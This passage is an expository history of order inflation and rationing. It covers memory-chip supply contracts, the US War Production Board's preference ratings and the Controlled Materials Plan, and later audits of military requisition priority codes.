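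SK hynix is nevertheless hedging against a glut. It plans to build the shells of new factories early, then open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. Gonçalves described the same practice in 2002. Building in stages shortens the time needed to add capacity, which made bubbles smaller in the simulations. It also postpones much of the spending until the company has had time to see whether the orders are real.

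### What the remedies cost an honest buyer

Non-cancellable orders remove the main attraction of ordering twice, because a buyer that needs 100 chips and places firm orders for 100 with each of two suppliers may have to pay for 200. But they also move the risk of a slump from the supplier to its customers, including honest buyers that misjudge their own sales. If a buyer commits to 100 chips a month for a year and its sales then fall by 30 percent, it must take 360 chips that it cannot use.

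Memory makers have moved partly in this direction. Micron told investors in 2026 that its new customer agreements, unlike earlier long-term contracts, contain specific multiyear commitments. By October, SK hynix had long-term contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Some of its customers asked for even longer terms, so they evidently consider a secure supply worth the commitment. Samsung wants to commit 60 to 70 percent of its 2030 capacity through such contracts. Buyers without them have to compete for the remaining supply.

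SK hynix also takes deposits to make sure that purchase plans turn into orders. How well this works depends on the size of the deposit. Suppose a chip costs $10 and the buyer loses $50 in profit for every chip it lacks. If the buyer forfeits a 10 percent deposit when it cancels, a duplicate order for 100 chips costs it at most $100. It recovers that if the duplicate order brings two chips it would otherwise have gone without. With a 50 percent deposit, the duplicate order would have to bring ten. The larger deposit deters duplicate orders more strongly, but an honest buyer must then tie up half the purchase price in advance and may lose it if its plans change. Small firms with little cash would find this hardest.

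Allocating chips by past purchases, which resembles the carmakers' turn-and-earn system, makes phantom orders useless but favors established customers. Suppose one buyer bought 80 chips last year and another bought 20, both now need 50, and the supplier has 90. Their past purchases entitle the first to 72 and the second to 18. If the first buyer asks only for the 50 it needs, the second can have the other 40. If the first claims its full share to stockpile or resell, the second, a growing company, gets only 18 of the 50 it needs.

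New customers may get nothing during a shortage. Wang (2026) reported in *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double* that a Japanese distributor stopped accepting new customers in 2026 because it could not fully supply its existing ones. Gonçalves had recommended a similar approach because serving fewer buyers or giving priority to preferred ones reduces the competition that inflates orders.

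An honest buyer that shares data on final demand can still order as much as it wants, but it gives up confidentiality, because it must show a powerful supplier who its customers are and how much those customers buy. Gonçalves also doubted that buyers would volunteer such data in a shortage, since a buyer that reveals its true sales may receive less than rivals that keep inflating their orders. This is a reason to require the data from every buyer, as the three memory makers reportedly do.

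Even then, each manufacturer sees only the orders it receives. Checking those would have helped Cisco, because its duplicate orders came through different distributors but all reached Cisco. A phone maker that needs 100 chips and orders 100 each from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron can give all three the same truthful sales figure, so no single order looks excessive. The suppliers would have to compare their order books to find the duplicates, and competitors that exchange such information could easily run into trouble with competition law. According to Tom's Hardware, the three companies are checking their customers independently.

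## American war production, 1940 to 1945

Memory makers cannot easily compare their order books, but during the Second World War the United States government could make manufacturers report theirs and could also decide whose order a factory filled first. The Army, the Navy, the Maritime Commission (which built merchant ships) and several other agencies each bought for their own programs but drew on the same steel, copper, aluminum, valves and motors. From January 1942, the War Production Board allocated these supplies under Donald Nelson, a former executive at the retailer Sears.

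The government first ranked orders by urgency and later rationed the most important metals. The Bureau of the Budget's official history, *The United States at War* (1946), treats the change as a hard-won success. Economic historians have since questioned how much the rationing contributed.

### How a rating moved an order up the queue

A *preference rating* was a grade on a purchase order. Manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders before lower-rated ones. If a pump factory received an A-2 order on Monday and an A-1 order on Friday, it had to fill the A-1 order first. Congress made these ratings possible in June 1940, when it allowed the president to put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones.

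According to *Defensive War*, the part of the official history that covers most of 1942, the War Production Board had the final authority to issue these ratings. But Nelson let the Army-Navy Munitions Board, a joint office of the two services, rate all orders for the Army, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the Coast Guard. Other manufacturers applied to the War Production Board, explained what they needed and why, and received a high rating, a low one or none. In June 1942 as many as 130,000 applications arrived in one week.

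Ratings were also "extensible", meaning that a contractor with an A-rated order could put the same rating on any material it judged necessary for the work. A shipyard could pass its rating to a pump maker, which could pass it to a foundry. This spared officials in Washington from rating every casting, but let the firms that benefited from a high rating decide how widely to use it.

### From A-1 to AAA

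The first priority scale had three letters, A, B and C, each with ten steps. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) explain in *The Paradox of Planning* why so many orders received the top rating. An official who gave every contract an A-1 could not be blamed if one ran late, and contractors tended to put an A-1 on every subcontract for similar reasons. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten levels, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added AA and AAA above them. A new level separated urgent orders from the rest only until enough other orders had received the same rating.

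After Japan cut off more than 90 percent of American crude rubber imports, Congress passed a bill in July 1942 to create a rubber agency whose certified needs would have come before all other deliveries. President Roosevelt vetoed it because he wanted to keep control of priorities in one place.

By then the rating system had broken down. *Defensive War* calls the problem "priority inflation" and compares a rating to a "hunting license", since it gave its holder the right to look for steel but no assurance of finding any. The people who issued ratings exceeded the quantities that the Board's Requirements Committee had set aside for each agency. Those quantities were also for a three-month period, but ratings never expired, so a contractor could use a rating from the spring to claim steel in the autumn that the committee had already promised to someone else.

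Suppose a plant can fill 60 of its 100 orders, and 20 of the 100 are urgent.

| Orders with the top rating | Urgent orders filled, on average |
|---|---|
| The 20 urgent ones | 20 |
| 60, including the urgent ones | 20 |
| 80, including the urgent ones | 15 |
| All 100 | 12 |

The top rating does no harm when 60 orders carry it, because the plant can fill them all. When 80 carry it, the plant fills three-quarters of them, and on average 5 of the 20 urgent orders go unfilled. Officials who watched only the number of top-rated orders could have missed the danger, which depends on how that number compares with the plant's capacity.

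These averages assume that the urgent orders are spread evenly through the queue. But according to *Full Tide of War*, the official history's account of the later war years, a manufacturer with more AA-1 orders for parts than it could fill had to take them in the order they arrived. If the 20 urgent orders were the last of the 80 to arrive, the plant would fill the other 60 and none of the urgent ones. Agencies therefore gained by ordering early, as the Shanghai supermarkets did.

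The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that built the atomic bomb, described in detail how it coped with priority inflation. Roosevelt had placed the project above all other war programs, but in July 1942 it received only an AA-3 rating, the same as other war construction, which helped hide its importance. Early in 1943 the District needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric and learned that 80 percent of the company's orders already carried an AA-1. It had to raise its order to AAA to get the equipment in time. The project's general rating later rose to AA-2X and then, in July 1944, to AA-1. Since other construction projects moved up at the same times, these increases mostly kept it from falling behind.

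AAA itself stayed rare. The War Production Board usually demanded a detailed justification for each use. The Manhattan District could not give one without revealing its secret work, so it had special permission to issue AAA ratings itself, but it reported every one within 24 hours. Between October 1944 and February 1945, AAA ratings covered about $22 million of orders across all programs, while American factories produced about $5 billion of munitions a month. The District accounted for 41 percent of that $22 million. The rating probably kept its value because somebody had to account for each use, whereas an official or contractor could hand out an A-1 without giving anything up.

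### Steel for ships that nobody could build yet

A high rating also did not limit how much its holder could order, or how early. When the War Production Board's staff reviewed the agencies' programs, they found steel in some shipyards that could not be used for another 18 months, while anti-submarine escort vessels needed steel immediately. Supply officers were also trying to finish some goods in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years before shipment. *Full Tide of War* adds that the Navy could receive electrical equipment for ships it would not launch for a year while the Army waited for parts for an urgent program.

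The clearest case of hoarding is the steel that some yards held long before they needed it. A yard that waited risked finding that later orders had obtained higher ratings, or that earlier orders with the same rating had taken the whole supply. Ordering too soon did little harm to the yard and mainly hurt other programs. The history doesn't give the number of yards or the tonnage, so it doesn't show how much this contributed to the shortage.

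Agencies also overstated their needs. They assumed too much steel for each tank, too many spare parts and too much ammunition, and they set delivery dates earlier than they needed. According to *Full Tide of War*, such errors were almost universal from February 1942, except in foreign orders. Some were probably honest, since nobody had produced weapons on this scale before and planners often lacked data on how much material each item took. But the services had asked for too little early on, and they continued to underestimate their need for components, so manufacturers expanded too late.

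The official historians blame much of the exaggeration on narrow loyalty. They write that few supply officers "knew about, thought about, or cared about" programs other than their own. This is a strong example of local optimization, because the officers all worked for the same government and were trying to win the same war. But agencies exaggerated partly to persuade industry to expand, which could have helped every program if more capacity was needed.

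### Sixty billion dollars of programs in a forty-billion-dollar year

In January 1942 the War Production Board added up what the services planned to produce that year. The plans totaled about $60 billion, but the Board estimated that the country could produce only $40 billion. Industry eventually beat that estimate by 10 percent but still fell about $16 billion short of the plans.

Funding no longer limited the agencies. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion for the war within six months, and the agencies placed contracts worth more than $100 billion in the first half of 1942. That was more than the economy had produced in its best previous year. Manufacturers accepted orders even when their plants were full, because they were confident that high ratings would get them the materials.

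Starting too much at once can reduce what a country finishes. Suppose a shipbuilding program has enough steel for 40 ships but starts 60 and divides the steel evenly. At the end of the year, all 60 ships are two-thirds complete and none can sail. Something similar happened in American factories in the summer of 1942, when scores of production lines stopped for short periods because they had run out of materials or parts.

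The excessive orders also caused longer-lasting waste, much as phantom orders can lead chipmakers to build too many factories. *Defensive War* describes new plants without enough workers or raw materials, and locomotive factories that switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more. In April 1942 the Board banned factory expansion without its approval, but it automatically approved any project the services requested.

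Economists at the War Production Board argued that the programs were impossible. Landon-Lane and Rockoff trace what became known as the feasibility problem to a March 1942 memorandum by Simon Kuznets. In October Robert Nathan, who chaired the Board's Planning Committee, reported that the agencies' programs for 1943 totaled $115 billion and could not be carried out. Generals and admirals defended their own programs and demanded cuts in civilian goods instead.

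High targets encouraged industry to produce as much as it could. The Board accepted this but objected to targets that nobody could meet. Factories ran ahead of schedule on easy items and fell behind on difficult ones. The armed forces often needed the two together, so extra shells, for example, would be of little use without enough guns.

The cuts came slowly. The Army's supply program for 1942, which apparently included items missing from the Board's January total, went through five versions:

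| Date | Army supply program for 1942 |
|---|---|
| February 1 | $62 billion |
| April 6 | $45 billion |
| May 29 | $38 billion |
| September 1 | $40 billion |
| November 12 | $31 billion |

The last figure was close to what industry delivered that year, but with only seven weeks left the Army was mostly accepting a result it could no longer change. The official historians considered such cuts essential to everything that followed. When claims exceed supply by half, a third of them will go unmet however well they are ranked. Cutting programs did not, however, settle which customer a steel mill should serve first or stop a shipyard from taking its steel too soon.

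### The Production Requirements Plan

The Board first tried to replace the ratings with the Production Requirements Plan, under which it dealt directly with each factory. A few manufacturers had joined voluntarily in December 1941. In June 1942 the Board ordered about 30,000 metalworking plants to take part from the third quarter, although *Full Tide of War* describes the plan as compulsory only for about 10,000 larger contractors, and only from October.

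Each plant reported its products, its orders and their ratings, the materials it had and those it would need. Officials in Washington added up the requests and compared the total with the expected supply. The Requirements Committee then divided the supply among the main programs, and the staff cut each plant's request and told the plant how much it could buy over the next three months.

This let officials match a plant's allotment of one metal to its allotment of another. Suppose a motor plant wants to build 100 machines, each with 3 tons of steel and 1 ton of copper, but can get only 60 tons of copper. Separate steel and copper offices might still give it the full 300 tons of steel, though it could use only 180. Under the new plan, officials could cut its steel to 180 tons and send the other 120 elsewhere. If the plant already had 50 tons of steel in its yard, they could cut the allotment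 to 130. The reports did reveal large surplus stocks.

Opponents thought the plan was far too complicated to run from Washington. Many manufacturers did not know how much of each metal went into each product, and makers of components seldom knew where their parts would end up. A plan built on existing orders could also leave too little for new weapons. Critics warned that a plant making a part for the Norden bombsight would have to close if officials lost its paperwork. Supporters replied that the Board would keep a reserve for emergencies and mistakes, and manufacturers would soon learn the procedure.

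The Army had another reason to object, because the plan would have taken away its power to assign ratings. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite a study by three historians of the wartime controls, who blamed the plan's failure on an understaffed and hurried administration as well as opposition within the Board. The plan had so little time that its poor results are weak evidence against the basic idea.

### The Controlled Materials Plan, step by step

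Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had led the Army-Navy Munitions Board, designed the replacement. The War Production Board announced his Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942, began applying it in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminum, in the hope that controlling these metals would bring most other production under control too.

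Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, describes two streams of paper, one carrying claims up to Washington and the other carrying allotments back down. The procedure worked as follows:

1. Subcontractors listed how much of each metal they needed to make one unit of their product. They sent these lists to the main contractors, who added their own needs and passed the totals to the agency that had placed the order.
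2. Each of these claimant agencies, such as the Navy or the Maritime Commission, submitted a claim to the Board. There were seven agencies at first and 14 by the summer of 1943.
3. The Requirements Committee compared the claims with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity of each metal for the quarter.
4. The agencies cut their programs to fit and divided their allotments among their main contractors.
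5. Contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest to subcontractors, together with an allotment number that served as a ration ticket.
6. The mills accepted the tickets, delivered the metal and reported their shipments to the Board.

Anyone who cheated could face a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The Board gave allotments directly to manufacturers whose goods had many buyers, since no single agency could represent all their customers.

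The plan needed thousands of administrators. The Board had to divide 13 categories of carbon steel and 21 classes of aluminum, among others, and one shipyard needed 763 kinds of steel plate every month. But the plan left far more decisions to others than its predecessor had. The Board no longer had to choose between individual subcontractors, and it dropped chemicals and many other materials from the list. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore regard the plan as a retreat from detailed central planning, although earlier historians often praised it as a triumph of that approach.

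### A queue and a ration

*Full Tide of War* describes the change from priorities to allotments as a change from a queue to a ration. Ratings decide who goes first in a queue, and each buyer can ask for as much as it likes when its turn comes, whereas a ration gives each buyer a fixed quantity and makes its place in line matter much less. According to Gropman, preference ratings no longer affected deliveries of the controlled metals, and all approved programs had an equal right to their allotments.

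A contractor that passed part of its allotment to a supplier had that much less for itself. Suppose the Navy gives a shipyard an allotment of 600 tons of steel. The yard keeps 450 and passes 150 to a pump maker, which keeps 100 and passes 50 to a valve maker. However long the chain becomes, the mills never receive claims for more than 600 tons. If the Navy had given the yard an AA-1 rating instead, the yard could have passed it down the chain, and all three firms could have used it to order as much steel as they wanted.

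The ration also shifted the harm from an exaggerated need onto the agency that exaggerated it. An admiral who gave a favorite cruiser the top rating might have delayed the Army's tanks, but if he now gave the cruiser too much steel, the Navy had less for its destroyers. *Controlled Materials Plan*, the Board's description of the system, provided for accounts that would prevent any agency from overdrawing its allotment.

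Agencies could still exaggerate their original claims, and had good reason to if they expected a cut. A similar incentive leads retailers to inflate their orders under the proportional rule. But the Requirements Committee used its own judgment and had no announced formula, so an agency could not calculate how much to add. Relying on judgment also left room for favoritism and pressure. In early 1942, when the committee was already dividing materials among the agencies, its members fought for their own programs, and railroads, farm machinery and workers' housing sometimes got too little.

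In 1943 an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute warned that the plan could also make large stocks permanent, because it based allotments on the metal in each product. Suppose a shipyard has 500 tons of steel in reserve and needs 300 tons for this quarter's ships. If its allotment depends only on the ships, it receives another 300 tons and ends the quarter with the same 500 in reserve. The government had separate rules to limit inventories, but the allotments did not make a yard use up its reserve. The Production Requirements Plan was better suited to uncovering hoards, because officials counted each plant's stock before deciding how much it could buy.

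### Valves, motors and other parts

The ration did not cover components, and by early 1943 many programs lacked valves and motors more than steel. Orders for these parts still carried ratings, so manufacturers with too many AA-1 orders continued to fill them by date. The Board already controlled the schedules for some scarce parts, such as compressors and jewel bearings, and in February 1943 it set out common rules and extended them to more parts. For the most critical group, buyers needed the Board's approval to place an order. The Board could also freeze a schedule it had approved, after which nobody could use a higher rating to move an order ahead of others.

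To choose sensibly between two orders for the same motor, officials had to know which ship each motor was for and when the yard would install it. From June 1943 the Board asked contractors in some programs to send this information to their suppliers. The scheme directly countered early ordering, because a date on a purchase order was no longer enough to claim the next motor. It also produced so much paperwork that the Board had to simplify the scheme in February 1944.

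Ratings remained useful for settling conflicts not foreseen in the schedules. The U.S. Naval Institute article argued that many requests for exceptional ratings in one field usually pointed to an underlying problem there. It also recommended giving preference to weapons that would reach the front soonest, so that an aircraft carrier due in 1943 would come before an identical one due in 1945. An agency could still lie about the date under this rule, but officials could check its claim against the ship's progress.

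### Whether the plan raised production

For decades most historians credited the Controlled Materials Plan with the American production boom. According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, the most influential account was by the journalist Eliot Janeway, who wrote in 1951 that the plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". The rise in munitions output from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943 seems consistent with this view.

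The official history gives more detailed support for the view that the government needed better controls. It was written with access to minutes, reports and the experience of officials, and it documents stopped production lines and impossible programs. This is good evidence of what went wrong under the ratings, but weaker evidence that the Controlled Materials Plan solved the problem, because the Board was also cutting programs, limiting civilian production and scheduling components at about the same time. The Bureau of the Budget had also helped design the Board's reorganization, so it was not a neutral observer.

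Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested the claim with monthly figures. By July 1943, when the plan became compulsory, munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. By Kuznets's separate estimates, war output rose only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of that year. In statistical tests, Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that total munitions production began to grow faster in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and slowed in December 1943. They found no acceleration in total output when the plan took effect.

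Janeway's version cannot be right, because most of the boom happened before the plan began. The plan could still have had a smaller effect. In one regression that controlled for the number of unemployed workers, monthly growth in munitions output was 1.16 percentage points higher after the plan began. But the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of almost 7.

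Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the plan is unlikely to have helped before it took effect, even though agencies and manufacturers had known about it since November 1942. The Board had little credibility by then, and a warning that steel would be rationed in a few months gave firms a reason to hoard it in the meantime. They also doubt that the plan prevented a later collapse, arguing that a factory with workers, machines and suppliers can usually keep going as long as orders arrive. The stoppages of 1942 weaken that argument, because the factories that stopped had orders but lacked materials.

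Their own explanation is that new factories took time to build, and that generous contracts drew firms and workers into war production much as high rewards had drawn people to California in the gold rush of 1849. That fits the timing, but the monthly figures cannot show what would have happened without controls, because the boom took place under ratings, program cuts and bans on civilian production. The output index also adds up the value of all munitions, so it cannot show whether the armed forces received shells and guns in the right proportions, and ensuring that they did was one of the main reasons for having a plan.

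### Whether it ended the exaggeration and hoarding

In the fourth quarter of 1943, agencies were still claiming more than the mills could supply, according to the Board's records. Steel is given in millions of short tons and the other metals in millions of pounds.

| Metal | Supply | Claimed by agencies | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
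| Alloy steel | 2.41 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 2.42 |
| Copper | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys | 1,819 | 2,175 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminum | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

Claims exceeded supply by 27 percent for carbon steel and 31 percent for copper, but only 3 percent for aluminum. A large claim is not necessarily false, because an agency might really have wanted to build that much. The last column is better evidence of inflated claims. The agencies received less than they had asked for and still did not hand all of it out. They passed on 81 percent of the carbon steel they had claimed and 73 percent of the copper. Some of the difference may reflect changed plans or emergency reserves, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff reasonably conclude that agencies had also padded their claims in expectation of a cut.

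They also take the unused allotments as a sign that metal was no longer very scarce, since buyers would not leave valuable allotments unused. The figures support this well for copper and aluminum, where the main users held allotments for less metal than the mills could supply. For carbon steel, these users still held allotments for about 3 percent more than the supply, so some buyers may have had trouble getting it.

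The Aircraft Resources Control Office in Dayton, Ohio, apparently overstated how much aluminum it needed for certain shapes. When the Board gave it less than it requested, it should have reduced its production plans, but for two quarters it did not. The cut had little effect because the office had allowed for it in advance.

The best evidence on hoarding comes from the Maritime Commission's shipyards, which recorded their steel stocks in months of use. These stocks reached their lowest point in August 1943, one month after the plan became compulsory. Landon-Lane and Rockoff accept that the plan may have contributed, but the decline had begun after May, when the yards were pushing for maximum production, and the stocks later recovered to about their earlier level. If the yards had learned from the plan to manage with smaller reserves, the stocks should have stayed low. The recovery is consistent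 with the warning that allotments could leave old inventories untouched. By 1944, however, shortages of engines and skilled labor were delaying shipbuilding more than shortages of steel, so a yard that held a large stock of steel was no longer depriving many ships of steel they could have used.

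## US military requisitions and their urgency codes

The American armed forces still rank orders by urgency, as they did during the Second World War, but a unit now controls only part of its own rating. When a battalion, ship or repair shop lacks something, it sends a *requisition*, a formal request for supplies from a central stock. Each requisition carries a priority code from 01 (highest) to 15, under rules called the Uniform Materiel Movement and Issue Priority System.

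In several audits between 1968 and 1991, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found high priorities assigned to goods that nobody needed urgently. It also found shortages and surpluses that came from faulty records and had little to do with exaggeration.

### How importance and urgency combine

Units take their codes from a table in the Defense Logistics Agency's *Priority Designators, Standard and Required Delivery Dates* (2015). A unit finds its code in the column for its importance, from level I (highest) to level V, and the row for how urgently it needs the item.

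| Urgency of the need | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Level V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cannot do its mission | 01 | 02 | 03 | 07 | 08 |
| B: can do it less well | 04 | 05 | 06 | 09 | 10 |
| C: routine | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

Higher authorities set the importance level using criteria in the Department of Defense's *DoD Supply Chain Materiel Management Procedures* (2014). The Secretary of Defense must approve every use of level I. Level II includes units in a combat zone and units due to deploy within 30 days. Level III includes units due to deploy in 31 to 90 days, and level V covers everyone not included in levels I to IV.

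The requesting unit itself declares the urgency as A, B or C. It may choose A if it cannot do its mission without the item, or will become unable to within 15 days (20 days overseas). B means that the unit can still operate without the item, but less effectively. C covers scheduled repairs, restocking and everything else.

Suppose an infantry battalion has orders to deploy in three weeks, which puts it in level II. If it cannot do its mission until it replaces a broken engine, its request for a replacement is coded 02. If it can still operate at reduced strength, the code is 05, and if it only wants a spare engine to keep in stock, the code is 12. A level V unit with the same three needs would use 08, 10 and 15.

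Routine requests always come last, so a level I unit restocking its shelves ranks behind a level V unit whose work is suffering. Among more urgent requests, a unit's importance can outweigh the urgency of its need. For example, the battalion's 05 request goes ahead of an 08 request from a level V unit that cannot operate at all.

The battalion cannot promote itself to level I, but it can claim that its spare engine is urgent. That moves the request from 12 to 02, ahead of a level III unit that really cannot operate. If every unit marked every request A, only the codes 01, 02, 03, 07 and 08 would remain in use. Supply staff could still rank requests by the importance of the unit, but no longer by urgency. The damage would therefore be more limited than under wartime preference ratings, where almost any order could end up with a top grade.

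A high-priority code can bring faster handling, air transport and an emergency purchase if the item is out of stock. It may also give a unit access to stock that routine requests can't draw on, because supply managers can reserve part of their stock for certain codes. A unit that honestly codes its request as a routine 12 may therefore get nothing even though the item is in stock.

### Surpluses and shortages in Vietnam

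Most of the errors described in GAO's *Need To Improve Management Of Army Supplies In Vietnam* (1968) began in the depots and the offices that managed them. The Army had about 50,000 people in Vietnam in June 1965 and 300,000 by December 1967. In September 1967 its three field depots received 376,600 requisitions. An inventory center decided how much the depots should hold and ordered the goods from the United States, aiming for this level:

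target stock = average daily demand × 195 days

The center allowed 135 days for delivery and 60 days for safety stock and normal use. GAO checked about 800 deliveries, which took 98 days on average. The Army then cut its allowance by 30 days, which lowered the value of its planned inventory by an estimated $71.5 million.

The demand figures were also wrong, for several reasons. One unit asked the Qui Nhon depot for 2,400 rifle slings. Qui Nhon had none, so it passed the request to the depot at Cam Ranh Bay. Both depots reported the request as demand, and the center counted 4,800 slings. Chipmakers can also double-count demand when a buyer orders twice, but here a programming error created the duplicate.

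Two depots never subtracted cancelled requests from their records, and the third did so only if somebody else asked for the same item that month. Units also used the wrong demand codes on 52 of the 237 requests the auditors checked. For example, units requested 49,720 rifle magazines to equip soldiers for the first time and for a single rebuilding program, but coded the requests as recurring use. The center expected the demand to continue and overstocked by 64,600 magazines.

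The largest single error was in the records for one motor, which showed no requests in January 1967, three in February and 200,003 in March. The computer therefore raised the target stock from 303 to 390,081. A manager rejected the new figure, but the program offered no way to correct the data behind it.

Even when the center had the right information, its staff often lacked the time to use it. In September 1967, when the center had 3,609 engines on order, a depot reported that the unit that wanted most of them had cancelled its request. The manager cancelled 3,599 of the engines, worth $1,166,000, only after the auditors pointed out the unit's cancellation. Nothing suggests that the unit had been trying two suppliers at once, so this was not a phantom order. In a sample of 145 items, the auditors found unneeded orders for 86, worth $8.4 million in total.

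As a result, the depots had too much of some goods and none of others. According to the center's records, they held more than they needed of over 45,000 items, and for about half of these the recorded stock was more than nine times the requirement. Meanwhile, each depot had run out of 36 to 40 percent of the items it was supposed to stock.

The true size of the surpluses is hard to know. When the depots counted 250 of the items with the most valuable apparent surpluses, they confirmed surpluses for only 31. The counts were also unreliable. One recount found 73,150 units of an item that a depot had just reported as out of stock. These errors also reduced the benefit of pooling. For 27 of the 145 sampled items, managers ordered more from the United States even though another depot in Vietnam could have supplied them.

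### The red ball loop

Poor records could also lead to requests that really were urgent. A *red ball* requisition was a high-priority order for a repair part that a piece of equipment could not run without. These orders received faster handling, including air shipment, but the depots left them out of the demand figures they sent to the center.

Over 60 days, the center saw three requests for one type of filter, while units sent 164 red ball requests for it. The table shows how this would affect the target stock if each request were for a single filter.

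| | Without red ball requests | With red ball requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in 60 days | 3 | 167 |
| Average per day | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| Stock for 195 days | About 10 filters | About 543 filters |

At the true rate of use, 10 filters would last less than four days. After that, any unit that needed one had an idle vehicle or machine and good reason to send another red ball request. That request would not count as demand either, so as units relied more on red ball requests, the center saw less of their demand. The target stayed low and the shortage continued.

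This could happen without anyone lying or hoarding, so checks on false urgency would not have helped. The solution was to count the requests, which the Army told its depots to do after the auditors explained the problem.

### Urgent salt shakers

Other high-priority requests were much harder to defend. In the three months to August 1967, the depots received 277,400 high-priority requests, or 26.3 percent of all requisitions. Priorities then ran from 01 to 20, and 01 to 08 counted as high. The auditors picked 106 high-priority requests for goods that did not seem essential to combat and visited the units that had sent them. They judged 76 of the priorities unjustified, and in most cases the units agreed.

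One headquarters housing office had ordered 150 refrigerators under urgency code 02. Other units used code 02 for a dictionary and code 05 for 200 salt shakers, 50 boxes of paper clips and an organ. Shortly after the auditors' first visit, the housing office sent three more high-priority requests, for 720 crystal liquor glasses.

These 76 requests make up 72 percent of the sample, but the auditors had chosen items that looked suspicious, so the share among all high-priority requests was probably lower. Some units said they believed a high code was the only way to be sure of getting an item quickly, and others said their superiors had told them to use one.

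This is strategic overstatement, unlike the duplicated slings or the missing red ball requests, and it was a fairly sensible response to the shortages. The inventory center had to send 169,800 of the 277,400 high-priority requests outside Vietnam because it had no stock in the country, so a unit with a routine request could expect a long wait. But every salt shaker requested at priority 05 took up handling and transport that other orders needed, which gave other units more reason to exaggerate.

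A high priority did not help when the Army had not yet bought the item. The Army's electronics buyers in the United States had 106 unfilled requests from Vietnam for radio oscillators, 35 of them with priority code 02. The buyers had begun the purchase in May 1966 but rejected the lowest bid because it arrived 20 minutes late. They finally gave the contract to the same bidder in July 1967.

Despite this, GAO concluded that the supply system had met the combat needs of units in Vietnam. The share of essential equipment out of service was generally below the Army's limits. The auditors credited this success to costly special measures, such as red ball shipments and separate supply systems for the CH-47 helicopter and the HAWK missile. They did not estimate the total cost, so we cannot tell from the audit how much of it was avoidable.

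A House subcommittee quoted in Heiser's *Logistic Support* (1974) called supply in Vietnam "a truly remarkable achievement" but asked whether it had involved unnecessary costs. Heiser, a general who had commanded the Army's main logistics organization there, reports that a program to reduce waste had brought estimated benefits of $9.3 billion by September 1972. That suggests considerable room for savings, but the program covered much more than false priorities, and Heiser had a stake in its success.

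### Later audits

High priorities were just as unreliable on orders to the Federal Supply Service, which bought common goods for civilian agencies and the armed forces. GAO's *Need for Improvements in the Federal Supply Service's Priority Requisitioning System* (1978) reports invalid codes on 79 percent of the high-priority requests in a sample of civilian and military requests from three regions. This is stronger evidence of widespread misuse than the Vietnam sample, because that sample consisted of items that already looked doubtful.

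False urgency also delayed honest routine requests, because depots had so much high-priority work. When the nearest suitable depot could not fill a high-priority request, a computer usually sent it to a depot farther away, which added about $1.06 million to transport costs in 1977. The Service thought its customers should correct the problem, since they chose the codes. GAO agreed that the customers were responsible, but thought the Service should also do what it could to enforce the rules.

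Naval shipyards had a particular reason to exaggerate urgency, because one missing part can hold up a ship's overhaul. GAO's *Procurement To Satisfy Requisitions For Out-Of-Stock Material Could Be Reduced* (1983) reports that the Philadelphia yard ordered parts about a year ahead under a routine code of 12 or 13. It normally raised the code to 05 or 06 when the overhaul was 60 days away, and to 02 or 03 at 30 days. For the aircraft carrier *Forrestal*, the yard used 02 or 03 about ten months ahead so that everything would arrive in time.

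The auditors found 245 such requests for the *Forrestal*, worth $2.1 million. The yard was open about its motive. It was ordering early, much as wartime shipyards collected steel long before they could use it. An earlier Navy audit of 23 bases and other shore facilities had found wrong urgency codes on 10 percent of requests at aircraft repair facilities and 65 percent at shipyards.

False urgency was expensive because a high code could lead the Navy to buy a single item separately instead of waiting for its next regular delivery. Two hundred of the *Forrestal* requests led to separate purchases. The auditors examined 54 of these and found that 18 were unnecessary, since regular orders would have arrived sooner or at least before the overhaul began. In another case, the Navy had already begun to buy ten motor reels at $1,243 each when it received a high-priority request for one more. It bought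 that one separately for $6,150, with delivery due two months after the regular order.

### Repeat orders and compulsory urgency

Some ordering patterns that look like hoarding have a harmless explanation. GAO's *Defense Inventory* (1991) analyzed about 17 million requests that the Defense Logistics Agency filled in the 1989 fiscal year. On about 755,000 occasions, a customer ordered the same item more than once on the same day. A Marine Corps base in Florida, for instance, sent 82 requests over three days, each for one oil can.

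The base placed separate orders because it was preparing 82 vehicles and found it easier to track a request for each, not because it wanted extra cans. Other customers gave similar reasons, so the repeat orders are poor evidence of ration gaming. The agency spent about $11 to process each small request. GAO estimated that combining orders would have saved $12.1 million a year, but the Department of Defense doubted this because depots often packed such orders together anyway.

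The evidence of false urgency is stronger but not conclusive. At the agency's electronics center, 43 percent of 3 million requests were for priority service. The rules gave a customer one day to get such a request to the center, and 61 percent took longer. The auditors reasoned that a customer in a real hurry would not delay sending the request. The Department replied that a unit might have to wait for funds, search for stock elsewhere or send its request through an office that forwarded orders in batches. These reasons could explain many short delays, but they are less convincing for the 149,000 requests that took more than 18 days to reach the center. The rules allowed at most 18 days for the entire process from order to delivery within the continental United States.

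When the Army supplied units with new equipment, such as tanks or radios, one program required it to order the first repair parts with a high priority, whether or not anyone needed them soon. A depot in Pennsylvania held some of these parts for as long as 363 days before sending them on.

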